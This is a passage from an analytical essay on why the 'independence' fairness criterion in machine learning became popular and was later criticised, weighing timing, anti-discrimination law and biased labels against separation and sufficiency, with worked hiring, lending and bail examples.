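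Other papers in the citation chain follow their sources more closely. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) cites earlier work for both the loss of accuracy and the weak protection of individuals. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives the same two reasons as the 2016 paper and cites it for them. It then presents equalized odds and equal opportunity as attempts to fix the shortcomings of independence, so Hardt's order of presentation had become a way of teaching the subject.

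Proponents of independence recognized before most of its critics that the criterion can rule out a perfect predictor. Kamiran and Calders treated the lost accuracy in their 2011 theorem as a tradeoff they accepted for independence. Five years later, Hardt's group treated much the same arithmetic as a reason to reject the criterion.

Some of the critics were also connected to one another. Hardt was an author of both the 2012 and the 2016 papers, so the second paper's citation of the first is partly a self-citation. The 2012 paper's acknowledgements include Aaron Roth, who later wrote *Fairness in Learning* with Joseph and others. A long list of papers repeating the same two objections is therefore weak evidence that many people had examined independence and found it inadequate.

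People may have believed the objections for reasons other than repeated exposure. Anyone can check the perfect-predictor point with the hiring example, so here citation spread a true statement under a slightly wrong name. Some authors who repeated the objections also thought about them. Joseph and colleagues say that independence is sometimes desirable and sometimes required by law. *Machine learning fairness notions* compares independence with other criteria and judges it particularly easy to game.

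### How reviewers received equalized odds

The fourth premise is the weakest. Reviewers criticized equalized odds before the paper that named it was published. Two of the NIPS reviewers objected that it assumes the recorded outcomes are fair, and one of them, who reported the least confidence of the six, still called this "a major flaw" after reading the authors' reply. A third asked whether it was fair to hold every group to the accuracy of the group that is hardest to predict. If a lender could predict repayment perfectly for only one group, equalized odds would stop the lender from making full use of that ability.

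Hardt and colleagues themselves admit a "possible shortcoming" of their criterion. They imagine two situations:

- In the first, the best available score combines an applicant's past financial activity with a stand-in for race, such as the language the family speaks at home.
- In the second, the best score is simply the applicant's wealth, which happens to be correlated with race.

The first score looks like racial profiling and the second doesn't, at least not obviously. But one can choose the numbers so that score, race and repayment are related in exactly the same way in both. Then either both scores or neither satisfy any criterion that depends only on those three quantities, including equalized odds, independence and sufficiency. They are more critical of sufficiency, which the best score satisfies in both situations. In their view, satisfying sufficiency shows that a score makes full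 use of race for prediction, not that it protects anyone from discrimination.

So one paper criticised all three criteria. But it attacks independence in strong language in the introduction, and discusses the limits of equalized odds only in the sixth section, after several pages of proofs. Readers who relied on the introduction for their account of the field would have learned only about the faults of independence. The reviewers' doubts were on a separate web page, which probably had far fewer readers than the paper. The fourth premise therefore holds only as a weaker claim about how visible the criticism was.

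Even that difference may have a cause other than timing. Foulds and Pan agree that criteria based on error rates attract much less criticism than independence. They argue that this is because a system can come closer to equal error rates by becoming more accurate, so the two aims don't inherently conflict. This reason would hold whichever criterion came first. Error-rate criteria also didn't go unchallenged for very long, since *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* criticized both equal error rates and calibration in 2018.

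### Two waves of criticism

The timing explanation also has to account for the four years between the two main criticisms of independence. The first, in *Fairness Through Awareness*, was fairly mild. The paper calls independence insufficient "by itself" but accepts that it is sometimes desirable. Three of the researchers who wrote it built a system around independence a year later, which they would hardly have done if they had mainly wanted to get rid of a rival. The stronger criticism, that independence was "seriously flawed", came only in 2016.

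By then researchers had a substitute they could use. Hardt and colleagues needed only the recorded outcomes and group labels, not a similarity measure, and they could apply their correction to a model someone else had trained. Critics' tone may have hardened more because a practical alternative was available than because independence had come first. No critic says so, and the dates alone can't prove it.

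The public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, is another possible explanation for the second wave, but Hardt and his co-authors had written at least part of their case against independence before the news organisation ProPublica published its investigation of the score in late May 2016. NIPS's *Call for Papers* (2016) gives a submission deadline of 20 May. One NIPS reviewer quotes an objection to independence from the submitted draft, in almost the same words as the October version. Another asks the authors to cite ProPublica in future versions, so the draft presumably didn't mention it. Hardt's blog post and the final paper appeared months after the investigation, and the dispute may have brought the paper more readers.

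### Whether a critic's motive matters

Someone with a motive for finding fault with something can still be right about the fault. If a carmaker reports that a competitor's brakes fail in the wet, it makes sense to test the brakes. The claim that independence rules out perfect prediction is easy to test, and it is true whatever Hardt hoped to gain by making it.

Motive matters more where readers have to rely on the critic's judgement. Hardt and colleagues say that independence "often cripples" the usefulness of predictions, but their evidence for how often this happens is one set of credit scores. Motive also affects what a critic leaves out. Someone promoting a new criterion has more reason to list the old one's faults than to ask whether the new one shares them. The target claim is about that comparison, so the critics' incentives are relevant to it even if each of their objections is correct.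 The same caution applies to people who defend independence with a related measure of their own, as Foulds and Pan do. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) took up the moral question directly in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*.

The texts show that the main critics had alternatives to offer and that Hardt wanted to see fewer papers on independence. They do not show that anyone attacked independence because it was a convenient target, or would have been as hard on another criterion in its place. That is an inference, though the reviews of the 2016 paper make it easier to assess. Suppose separation had been the standard criterion and somebody had proposed independence as an improvement. That paper would probably have raised the same objection as two of the reviewers, that separation relies on the records and so treats past discrimination as the truth. The objection is serious,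 and repeating it often enough could have damaged separation's reputation. But the paper could not have objected that separation forbids a perfect predictor, because it doesn't. Timing therefore cannot explain why critics were able to make that objection to independence.

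## The view that law and biased labels led researchers to independence

Critics' incentives may explain some of the attacks on independence, but not why so many researchers had adopted it. They may have had good reasons. American courts and agencies had compared selection rates for decades before computer scientists did. The records that models learn from are also often biased, so defining fairness by recorded outcomes is risky. If these reasons were decisive, researchers would have adopted independence regardless of the order in which the criteria appeared.

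### From Griggs to the four-fifths rule

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court barred a power company from using intelligence tests and high-school diplomas to choose workers. Both were closely correlated with race, and the Court held that this correlation could make them unlawful even if the company never considered race itself. The decision gave rise to the doctrine of disparate impact.

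Federal agencies then had to decide which employers' tests to investigate. They followed different guidelines until 1978, when four of them jointly issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. As Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, only employers whose tests had an adverse impact on a protected group had to show that the tests were valid, which was complex and expensive. The agencies therefore needed a quick way to recognise adverse impact, and they chose the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate was below 80% of the highest group's rate, they generally treated that as evidence of adverse impact.

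The agencies illustrated the rule with an employer who hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, a ratio of 0.5, which is well below 0.8. With the same 48 white hires, the employer would have passed by hiring 20 Black applicants. Independence would have required 24, so the rule is a looser version of independence.

Failing the rule doesn't mean that an employer has broken the law. In court, a disparate impact case has three steps:

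1. The plaintiff shows, usually with statistics, that a practice screens out a protected group disproportionately.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would serve the employer equally well.

### The rule as a mathematical test

The clearest case of a legal motive in computer science is a paper by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They thank a colleague for pointing them to *Griggs*, "which helped to set us down this path". Under their definition, a set of decisions has disparate impact if

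P(Ŷ = 1 | A = minority) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = majority) ≤ 0.8

This formula only checks past decisions. Feldman and colleagues also wanted to check a dataset in advance, without seeing the employer's algorithm. In their method, an auditor tries to predict each applicant's group from the applicant's other characteristics. If the auditor can't do much better than chance, no algorithm that uses only those characteristics can select the groups at very different rates.

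They measure the auditor's success by the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in the two groups. Random guessing gives 1/2. They prove that a dataset allows disparate impact if and only if someone can predict group membership from it with a balanced error rate of at most

1/2 − β/8

where β is the share of the minority that the employer selects.

The proof treats hiring decisions as guesses about group membership. In the agencies' example, the auditor guesses that everyone hired is white and everyone rejected is Black. This guess is wrong for the 40% of white applicants who were rejected and the 30% of Black applicants who were hired, so the balanced error rate is 35%. That is below the threshold of 1/2 − 0.30/8, or 46.25%, which agrees with the finding of disparate impact.

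For guesses of this kind, the balanced error rate is 1/2 minus half the gap in selection rates, so it equals 1/2 exactly when the selection rates are equal, which is independence. Feldman and colleagues started from a rule that tolerates some disparity, but the strictest version of their test requires independence.

Their repair method aims at that limit. It replaces each person's value on a characteristic with the value at the same rank in a distribution midway between the groups'. In their invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get a repaired score of 625. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group, but the score no longer shows which group they belong to.

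The loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets. On the census income data, full repair lowered accuracy, averaged over the two income classes, from about 74% to 72%. On a set of German credit records, average accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. An employer or lender can repair the data partially and lose less accuracy. Feldman and colleagues add that lower accuracy may be desirable if a model was accurate only because it had learned past discrimination.

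They also discuss a legal problem with any such repair. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their disparate impact. The Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the candidates who would have been promoted. An employer who adjusts scores by group to avoid liability for disparate impact may therefore become liable for discriminating against the candidates who lose out.

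### How far the law explains the early work

Feldman and colleagues released their paper in December 2014, when independence was already the usual goal for fair classifiers. Their motive can explain why they chose independence, but not why others had chosen it five years earlier.

The evidence from those years is mixed. Feldman and colleagues note that Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini had already studied the 80% rule as one of a larger class of measures. But Kamiran and Calders had argued mainly from statistics, and Kamishima's group partly from privacy.

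Pedreschi's group worked in Italy and Kamiran and Calders in the Netherlands, where American enforcement guidelines did not apply. European Union law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. The EU's equality directives of 2000 define it without a numerical threshold. European law therefore gave researchers a reason to look at the effects of decisions but no formula to program, which may be why Pedreschi's group examined an American rule of thumb.

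The legal influence is easier to see in later practice. Hertweck and colleagues attribute the popularity of independence in human resources to the 1978 guidelines and cite evidence that vendors of hiring software treat the four-fifths rule as a hard constraint. But this influence mostly explains why independence lasted in one industry.

### When the records are biased

The argument from data doesn't depend on any country's law. The earlier hiring example used a predictor that matched biased records perfectly, but the same problem arises with one that makes mistakes.

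Suppose an employer uses a model to decide which trainees to keep, and tests it on the files of 100 past trainees from each of two groups. In each group, 50 were good at the job. Managers rated all 50 of them good in the first group but only 30 in the second. The model selects 80% of the trainees rated good and 10% of the rest in each group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Good at the job | 50 | 50 |
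| Rated good by managers | 50 | 30 |
| Selected, of those rated good | 40 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Selected, of those not rated good | 5 (10%) | 7 (10%) |
| Selected in total | 45 | 31 |
| Selected, of those good at the job | 40 (80%) | 26 (52%) |

An auditor who uses the managers' ratings will find equal true and false positive rates in the two groups, so the model satisfies separation. But a good trainee in the first group has an 80% chance of staying, and one in the second group has only a 52% chance. The second group has 50 good trainees, and the 26 who stay are 24 whom managers rated good and 2 of the 20 whom they overlooked. An auditor who compares selection rates will notice a problem, because their ratio is 31/45, or 0.69, which fails the four-fifths rule.

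Independence is better at detecting this bias than at repairing it. To equalise selection rates, the employer would have to keep 14 more trainees from the second group. If it picked them at random from the 69 it had rejected, only about 5 would be good at the job and about 9 would be bad at it. A good trainee's chance of being kept would rise to about 62%, still well short of 80%.

Comparing selection rates also cannot show whether the records are biased. If only 30 trainees in the second group had really been good at the job, the ratings would have been unbiased, but the same model would still have selected the same 45 and 31 people.

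Feldman and colleagues had the same difficulty with the firefighters' exam. In their experiments, they treated a combined score of 70% as the correct standard for promotion but acknowledged that the exam may not have measured firefighters' ability perfectly.

### Two assumptions about measurement

Since the records can't settle whether they are biased, somebody has to make an assumption. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, set out the main options. All three had also worked on the disparate impact paper. They describe decisions as a passage through three "spaces":

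- The construct space contains the qualities on which a decision ought to depend, such as a college applicant's intelligence and perseverance.
- The observed space contains measurements of those qualities, such as grades and test scores.
- The decision space contains the results, such as admission or rejection.

Under the assumption "what you see is what you get", the measurements are nearly accurate, meaning that the distance between any two people in the observed space differs from their distance in the construct space by at most a small amount, ε. Under "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of qualities in the construct space, even if their measurements differ. Friedler and colleagues define the distance between two groups as how far, on average, the members of one group would have to be moved to match the distribution of the other.

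In the trainee example, the groups are equal but the ratings are inaccurate. The second assumption is therefore true and the first is false.

Each assumption supports a different approach to fairness. If measurements are accurate, a college that treats applicants with similar scores alike also treats applicants of similar ability alike, which is what individual fairness requires. If groups are equal in ability, a college that gives each group the same distribution of decisions adds almost no disparity between them, however distorted the measurements are. This is because the groups start close together in ability and end close together in decisions.

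That guarantee no longer holds if the groups really differ. Suppose one group is somewhat more able and a biased test exaggerates its lead. Equal acceptance rates then remove the real part of the lead along with the false part, and members of the more able group get worse decisions than their ability warrants. Friedler and colleagues conclude that methods that enforce equal outcomes between groups are unfair if measurements are accurate.

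According to Friedler and colleagues, fairness-aware data mining began with the problem of structural bias, meaning measurements that distort groups differently, and its methods often assumed that groups were equal. This is some support for the view that researchers had a reason for choosing independence. But Friedler and colleagues also say that the assumption was often implicit, and the inventors of a method may not have had the reason that later readers find in it. The best candidates for researchers who did have this reason are Kamiran and Calders, who admitted that agreement with biased records was a debatable goal.

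The framework also doesn't cover separation or sufficiency. It shows when independence is preferable to individual fairness, so the argument against error-rate criteria has to rest on examples like the one above.

### Why injustice doesn't settle the matter

"We're all equal" has another reading, which Friedler and colleagues treat as mathematically equivalent. On this reading, the groups may really differ in ability, but only because of circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of their local schools, so a college should treat them as if they were equal.

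Hertweck and colleagues argue that this reading needs separate treatment. They add an earlier stage, the potential that people are born with, and call whatever turns equal potential into unequal ability "life's bias". They borrow an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, in which women have worse records of repaying loans. The records may be misleading because lenders gave men more leeway over late payments. Or they may reflect life's bias, because women are more often single parents and so find it harder to repay.

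Life's bias need not always be unjust. Hertweck and colleagues mention the view that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if the children gain an advantage and the habit is more common in some cultures than others. They therefore consider a more careful rule, that a system should satisfy independence if and only if groups have equal potential and either the measurements are biased or life's bias is unjust. They use two hypothetical cases to reject this rule.

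In the first case, a severe congenital disorder is more common in one group because discrimination has left mothers in that group poor and living near polluting factories. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines. Doctors can predict perfectly which children will need it, so they treat the disadvantaged group more often, which violates independence. Equal treatment rates would mean withholding the treatment from someone who needs it or giving migraines to someone who doesn't. Nobody has any reason to prefer that, so the injustice behind a difference between groups isn't enough to make independence right.

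In the second case, rescue drones search for people after a flood. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other mostly in the suburbs, and injustice did not influence where anyone chose to live. A drone saves more people in the city, so a system that maximises rescues might give city residents ten times the suburban residents' chance of survival. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness requires equal chances here, though a good system would balance fairness against the number of lives saved. Independence can therefore be right where no injustice has occurred. They admit that this case is less secure than the first, and someone who thinks rescuers should simply save as many people as possible will not accept it.

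Neither case counts against the argument from biased labels, because neither involves inaccurate records. The first case does undermine a general policy of using independence to compensate for social injustice. Whether that compensation makes sense depends on what is being allocated. Most people who apply for a job or a loan want it, but nobody wants an unnecessary medical treatment.

Early researchers usually tested their methods on census income records, where the label is mainly a fact about pay rather than a manager's opinion of ability, although pay may itself reflect discrimination. For those data, the case for independence therefore depends more on the argument that differences between groups are unjust than on the stronger argument that the labels are false.

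### The charge that researchers misread the law

Legal scholars have criticized the other half of the explanation, which concerns the law. Raghavan and Kim point out that the four-fifths rule has never been a legal definition of discrimination. The 1978 guidelines called it a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies, and courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive. An employer can satisfy the rule and still lose in court.

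The rule does not account for sample size. If one firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, both have a ratio of 0.67 and fail. But if the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. The ratio also depends on how selective an employer is. A firm that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails with a ratio of 0.75, while a firm that hires 90% and 73% passes, despite a gap of 17 percentage points.

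*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces how the rule changed as computer scientists borrowed it. The agencies treated a low ratio as evidence of adverse impact in employment, whereas Feldman's group defined disparate impact as a low ratio, in any kind of decision. The new formula also always compares the minority with the majority, while the agencies compare each group with whichever group has the highest selection rate. If an employer hired 60% of the minority and 30% of the majority, the ratio would be 2 under the new formula and the employer would pass. Under the agencies' rule, the ratio would be 0.5 and the employer would fail.

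The 80% figure was a compromise. Watkins and Chen trace it to California's 1972 guidelines. According to one participant, some of the people involved wanted 70% and others 90%, and the state's enforcement staff could not be expected to run proper significance tests.

The charge of misreading is only partly fair to Feldman's group, who seem to have simplified the law knowingly. They state that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", that disparate impact is not illegal in itself, and that business necessity can excuse it. They also say that results with a ratio above 1 are unfair to the majority. Watkins and Chen acknowledge that the paper limited its claims, but they cite the wrong passage as evidence. The phrase they quote, "notational convenience only", refers to how the paper numbers the two groups, not to the choice of four-fifths.

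People who built software on such work were often less careful. In 2022, Watkins and Chen found that six of the seven fairness tools they examined suggested an 80% threshold. One of these, Aequitas, also applied it to false positive rates, which has no basis in the guidelines. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which summarizes methods for reducing bias, lists the 2014 repair method as part of IBM's toolkit AI Fairness 360. It describes the method as changing people's labels, but the original method changes the other characteristics and leaves the labels alone. This is consistent with path dependence, in which each group of developers builds on the previous group's version of the law.

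The case for independence as a form of legal compliance has also weakened. Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had rejected the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's disparate impact guidelines, in part because they press employers to make decisions based on race. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines. These developments don't bear on what motivated researchers in 2009.

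### Whether a mistaken reason makes an accident

A choice based on a mistake is an accident only if researchers would have chosen differently had somebody corrected it.

A closer reading of the case law probably wouldn't have led computer scientists away from independence. The statistical tests that courts prefer to the four-fifths rule, such as Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test, also compare selection rates. Raghavan and Kim call all of them "statistical parity tests". A computer scientist who knew the case law well would have dropped the 80% threshold and worried more about sample size, but would still have started by asking whether groups were selected at different rates. The misreading of the law explains the number 0.8 and the habit of calling a ratio "disparate impact" better than it explains the interest in independence.

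The law may also explain how researchers used independence. In court, unequal selection rates only start an inquiry. The employer's defence then usually requires evidence about how well people perform, which is closer to what separation and sufficiency measure. Computer scientists turned the first step into the goal and trained models to be as accurate as possible while keeping selection rates nearly equal. If they had modelled the whole legal procedure, they would have needed a criterion based on outcomes much sooner.

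The two settings also differ in the data available. Someone who challenges an employer's past decisions often lacks the information that more sophisticated tests would need, which is part of the reason courts rely on selection rates. Developers usually have recorded outcomes for the people in their training data, and Raghavan and Kim urge them to use this information. The QWERTY keyboard's layout similarly solved a problem that later machines no longer had. To the extent that researchers copied the courts' comparison without asking why courts used it, their focus on independence was an accident in David's sense, even though they had a reason for it.

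The argument from biased labels, by contrast, would have applied even if researchers had already known about equalized odds, because outcomes recorded by prejudiced managers are a poor standard of fairness. Researchers who chose independence for that reason did not do so by accident. But few of the early papers state the reason clearly, and Feldman's group, which had the most explicit legal motive, adopted independence after it was already popular.

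## The view that independence was criticised for real defects

The critics of independence may have been right about its faults, even if there were good reasons for adopting it. To see how much timing matters, one can check whether each of their objections also applies to separation and sufficiency. Timing could explain why critics singled out independence for a fault that all three criteria share, but not why they criticised it for a fault that only independence has.

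The hiring example is enough for most of these tests. It has 60 qualified people in the first group of 100, 40 in the second, and accurate records.

### The three examples of 2012

*Fairness Through Awareness* describes three situations in which independence holds but the outcome is unfair to individuals.

In the first, "reduced utility", a firm doesn't understand a minority's culture. The most talented students in the majority go into finance and the less talented into engineering, while in the minority it is the other way round. A firm that looks for talent among economics students will therefore choose the less talented members of the minority.

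Suppose 50 people in each group of the hiring example studied finance and 50 studied engineering. In the first group, 45 of the finance students and 15 of the engineers are qualified. In the second, 5 of the finance students and 35 of the engineers are. A company that hires all the finance students takes 50 people from each group, so it satisfies independence. Of the three criteria, only independence has this fault, because the policy violates the other two. It violates separation because the company hires 75% of the qualified people in the first group but only 12.5% of those in the second. It violates sufficiency because 90% of the hires from the first group are qualified, but only 10% of those from the second are.

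The "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a firm deliberately hires unqualified members of a group to justify rejecting the group later, is harder to assign. Separation rules out the crude version, because a firm that hires no unqualified people from one group can't hire any from the other. Sufficiency has much the same effect on yes/no decisions, since the share of hires who are qualified must be the same in both groups.

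Dwork and her colleagues also mention a subtler version that apparently occurs in practice. Auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, and the firm meets the number but takes less care to invite the strongest ones. Separation doesn't prevent this. The firm could hire the best 30 of the 60 qualified people in the first group and the weakest 20 of the 40 in the second. It would have hired half of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, so separation would hold. Anyone who later compared the two sets of employees would still find the second group's work worse.

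This is possible because the label records only whether people are qualified, not how good they are. Sufficiency has the same limitation. In the earlier example of a test with equally reliable results, the company hired 16 qualified and 4 unqualified people from the second group. It could replace those 16 with the group's 16 weakest qualified people without changing any of the percentages.

The remaining example, "subset targeting", works because a rule can be fair to a group on average but unfair to part of it. An advertiser might show an advertisement to members of a minority who are likely to want the product, and to people outside the minority who are very unlikely to want it. Both groups see the advertisement equally often, but nearly everyone who clicks on it belongs to the minority.

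Foulds and Pan quote a simpler case from Kearns and others, in which a classifier accepts only black men and white women. Men and women then have equal acceptance rates, and so do black and white people, but the classifier rejects every black woman.

A small change makes this case satisfy all three criteria. Suppose a company has 400 applicants, with 100 each of black men, black women, white men and white women, and half of each group is qualified. The company hires all the qualified black men and all the qualified white women. It has then hired 25% of the applicants of each race and each sex. Within each race and each sex, it has hired half of the qualified applicants and none of the unqualified, so everyone hired is qualified, as are a third of those rejected. Independence, separation and sufficiency therefore all hold for race and for sex, even though the company hired no black women or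 white men.

Foulds and Pan's remedy is to define finer groups, such as black women, and protect those as well. That works for any of the three criteria.

### How much freedom each criterion leaves

Hardt and colleagues objected in 2016 that independence lets a firm accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another. They added that this can happen unintentionally when the firm has little or no training data about one of the groups.

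Suppose the company knows exactly who is qualified in the first group and knows nothing about individuals in the second. It hires 50 qualified people from the first group and 50 people at random from the second, of whom about 20 will be qualified. This satisfies independence, but the company has hired 83% of the qualified people in the first group and 50% in the second. It has also hired none of the unqualified people in the first group and half of those in the second, so it fails separation. Everyone it hired from the first group is qualified, compared with 40% from the second, so it fails sufficiency too.

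For each group, the statistics of a yes/no rule depend only on how many qualified and how many unqualified people it selects. Independence is so permissive because it fixes only the total of these two numbers. If the company hires 50 qualified people from the first group, it may hire any 50 people from the second. These could be all 40 qualified people and 10 unqualified ones, or 50 unqualified people.

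Separation and sufficiency each fix both numbers. To match the first group under separation, the company would have to hire about 33 people from the second group, all qualified. Under sufficiency it would have to hire 25, all qualified, because 20% of the people it rejects from each group would then be qualified. Neither criterion determines which qualified people get the jobs, but both leave much less room for abuse than independence does. So for yes/no decisions, the objection that independence is too weak is fair.

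Scores, however, can be calibrated within groups and still lead the company to reject every qualified person in one group. Suppose the company gives each qualified person in the first group a score of 1 and everyone else in that group a 0. It gives everyone in the second group a 0.4, the group's average. These scores are calibrated, since 40% of the people who score 0.4 are qualified. If the company hires everyone who scores above 0.5, it hires 60 people from the first group and nobody from the second, which has 40 qualified people.

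A company would have these scores if it had full information about one group and none about the other. The lack of data that Hardt and colleagues cited against independence can therefore also produce a perfectly calibrated score. They noticed part of this problem, pointing out that calibration alone doesn't imply non-discrimination by their measure.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel centred their criticism of calibration on this problem in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They imagine a bank that wants to turn away black applicants. Black and white people in the same neighbourhood default equally often, but black applicants tend to live in neighbourhoods with more defaults. The bank scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated, yet it can use them to refuse nearly all black applicants, including many who would repay. This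 resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole districts.

Conversely, if the average white defendant is low-risk, a court could use the same trick to avoid detaining any white defendants, by giving them all scores near their group's average.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) objects that predictive parity, which requires only that selected people be equally likely to be qualified in each group, allows an arbitrarily large gap between groups. The company could hire all 60 qualified people from the first group and one qualified person from the second, and all its hires from each group would be qualified.

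The other objection is that calibration is "not robust to post-processing", which means that it can be lost when the score is turned into something else. In the example with scores of 0.4, the company rejects no qualified people from the first group, but 40% of the people it rejects from the second are qualified. The decisions therefore violate sufficiency even though the scores satisfied it. Independence and separation don't have this weakness. If a score is unrelated to group membership, so is any decision based only on that score. Hardt and colleagues make the corresponding point about equalized odds.

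### A harm that independence prevents

The 2012 paper is usually remembered for its objections to independence, but it also contains one of the better arguments for it, which comes from the case of a loan advertiser and a minority with mostly low credit scores. In a population of 1,000, 90 of the 100 minority members have poor credit, as do 90 of the other 900 people.

The advertiser shows good loan offers to people with good credit and worse offers to the rest. This treats similar people similarly, so it satisfies individual fairness. But if the advertiser dislikes the minority, it can replace the worse offer with a hostile message designed to drive customers away. It then loses 90% of the minority but only 10% of everyone else.

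Separation and sufficiency don't prevent this either. If the label is good credit, the advertiser shows the good offer to exactly the people with good credit, which makes it a perfect predictor, and a perfect predictor satisfies both criteria. Independence does prevent it, because it requires both groups to see the good offer at the same rate, and here 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority see it. The paper also credits independence with neutralising "redundant encodings", which are other characteristics that reveal a person's group. If the outcome is unrelated to group membership, the number of such characteristics in the data makes no difference.

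The paper's method for "fair affirmative action", which guarantees independence up to a small chosen error, has two steps:

1. Match each member of the minority with one or more members of the majority, so that the matches cover the majority evenly and the people matched are as similar as possible. Minority members who resemble each other must get similar matches.
2. Choose treatments for the majority that treat similar people similarly, taking into account how well each treatment would suit the minority members matched with them. Each minority member then gets the treatment of their matches, or a random choice among those treatments.

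Because the matches cover the majority evenly, both groups receive the same mix of treatments. Similar people within each group still get similar treatment. According to the paper, the method partly protects against the self-fulfilling prophecy, because a firm can no longer freely choose the wrong members of the minority.

The paper addressed the weakness of independence by adding a second requirement to it. The 2012 objections are good reasons not to use independence alone, but they don't show that a fair system should violate it.

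### The perfect predictor

In their other objection, Hardt and colleagues do say that a fair system may have to violate independence. They say that a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome", and independence is the only one of the three criteria that can rule it out.

No company has a perfect predictor, but the conflict doesn't begin only at perfection. Suppose that a hiring test is right about everyone with probability a, whatever their group. The gap between the groups' selection rates is then

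20 × (2a − 1) percentage points

A test that is right half the time selects the same share of each group. At 80% accuracy the gap in selection rates is 12 points, at 90% it is 16, and at 100% it is 20. The company satisfies separation at every level of accuracy, but it moves further from independence as the test improves. A company that must satisfy independence may therefore have less reason to improve its test, or may have to discard some of what it learns.

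The objection assumes that the records are unbiased and that a good decision is the same thing as a correct prediction. Foulds and Pan also question the second assumption. They distinguish the statistical task of predicting who will repay a loan from the economic task of deciding who should get one. Repayment may be only a convenient stand-in for a good lending decision, and even a lender with perfect foresight might reasonably depart from it to reduce inequality.

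They compare this to a parent with one toy and two children who have behaved almost equally well. The parent could give the toy to the slightly better-behaved child, but many people would think it fairer to make the children share. This shows that accurate judgements about merit don't always settle how to distribute something. The comparison is less persuasive for jobs that require skill, where hiring unqualified people can harm customers and colleagues.

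Still, people who trust the records and think that merit should decide who gets hired have a reason to reject independence that doesn't apply to the other two criteria. They would have had this reason in 2009 even if separation had come first.

### What fairness costs when predictions are imperfect

Hardt and colleagues use the perfect predictor to illustrate a broader complaint that independence often makes predictions much less useful. On their credit data, independence cost lenders more than separation (equalized odds) did. It is less clear whether this holds generally, because separation can also make predictions much less useful when they are imperfect.

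The company in the earlier example knows everything about the first group and nothing about the second. With no fairness requirement, it would make the fewest errors by hiring the 60 qualified people from the first group and nobody from the second. Its only errors would be the 40 qualified people it misses in the second group. Under independence, its best option is to hire 60 people from each group, choosing at random in the second, which causes about 52 errors.

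Separation reduces accuracy much more here. In the second group, the company can't select qualified people at a higher rate than unqualified ones, because it can't tell them apart. Separation therefore requires it to select both at the same rate in the first group too, so it can't use its perfect information about that group. Whatever rate it chooses, it makes about 100 errors in 200 decisions.

Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in this, because the company bears the loss from poor prediction, rather than the group it knows little about, and can reduce that loss by collecting better data. This is a reasonable argument for accepting lost utility, but defenders of independence can make a similar one. Benger and Ligett's *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* devotes an appendix to the conflict between separation and a predictor's overall performance.

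Corbett-Davies and Goel used real data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, to compare how much is lost by equalising different rates. Police had rearrested 21% of the black defendants and 12% of the white defendants for violent offences. Suppose a judge should detain anyone whose risk of violent reoffending is above 25%, which means accepting four detentions to prevent one more violent crime. The table shows the thresholds that equalise each rate with the smallest loss.

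| Goal | Threshold for black defendants | Threshold for white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Same standard for everyone | 25% | 25% |
| Equal false positive rates | 31% | 17% |
| Equal detention rates (independence) | 31% | 16% |

(Corbett-Davies and Goel print the lower thresholds against black defendants. This must be a slip, because they go on to say that white defendants face the stricter standard.)

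Equal false positive rates are only half of what separation requires, but they require almost the same thresholds as independence. In both cases, the judge detains some white defendants whose risk is below 25% and releases some black defendants whose risk is above 25%. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that if most violence happens within communities, both communities are worse off than under a single standard.

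Corbett-Davies and Goel also doubt that equal error rates always encourage better data, because a court could equalise false positive rates by discarding information. In Broward County, the predictions were about as good for black defendants as for white defendants. The chance that a randomly chosen reoffender got a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't reoffend was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but the false positive rates still differed. They then made the predictions for black defendants worse by giving groups of high-risk and low-risk people their average score. The false positive rates became equal when that chance had fallen to 0.57 for black defendants, barely better than a coin toss.

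In 2018, critics made much the same charge of lost utility against both criteria. Corbett-Davies and Goel grouped independence and equal false positive rates together as "classification parity", although they noted that independence isn't strictly a measure of error. The expanded 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, which has three more authors, argues that formal definitions of fairness typically lead to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning that some available alternative would do better on every goal.

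### Räz's defence of independence

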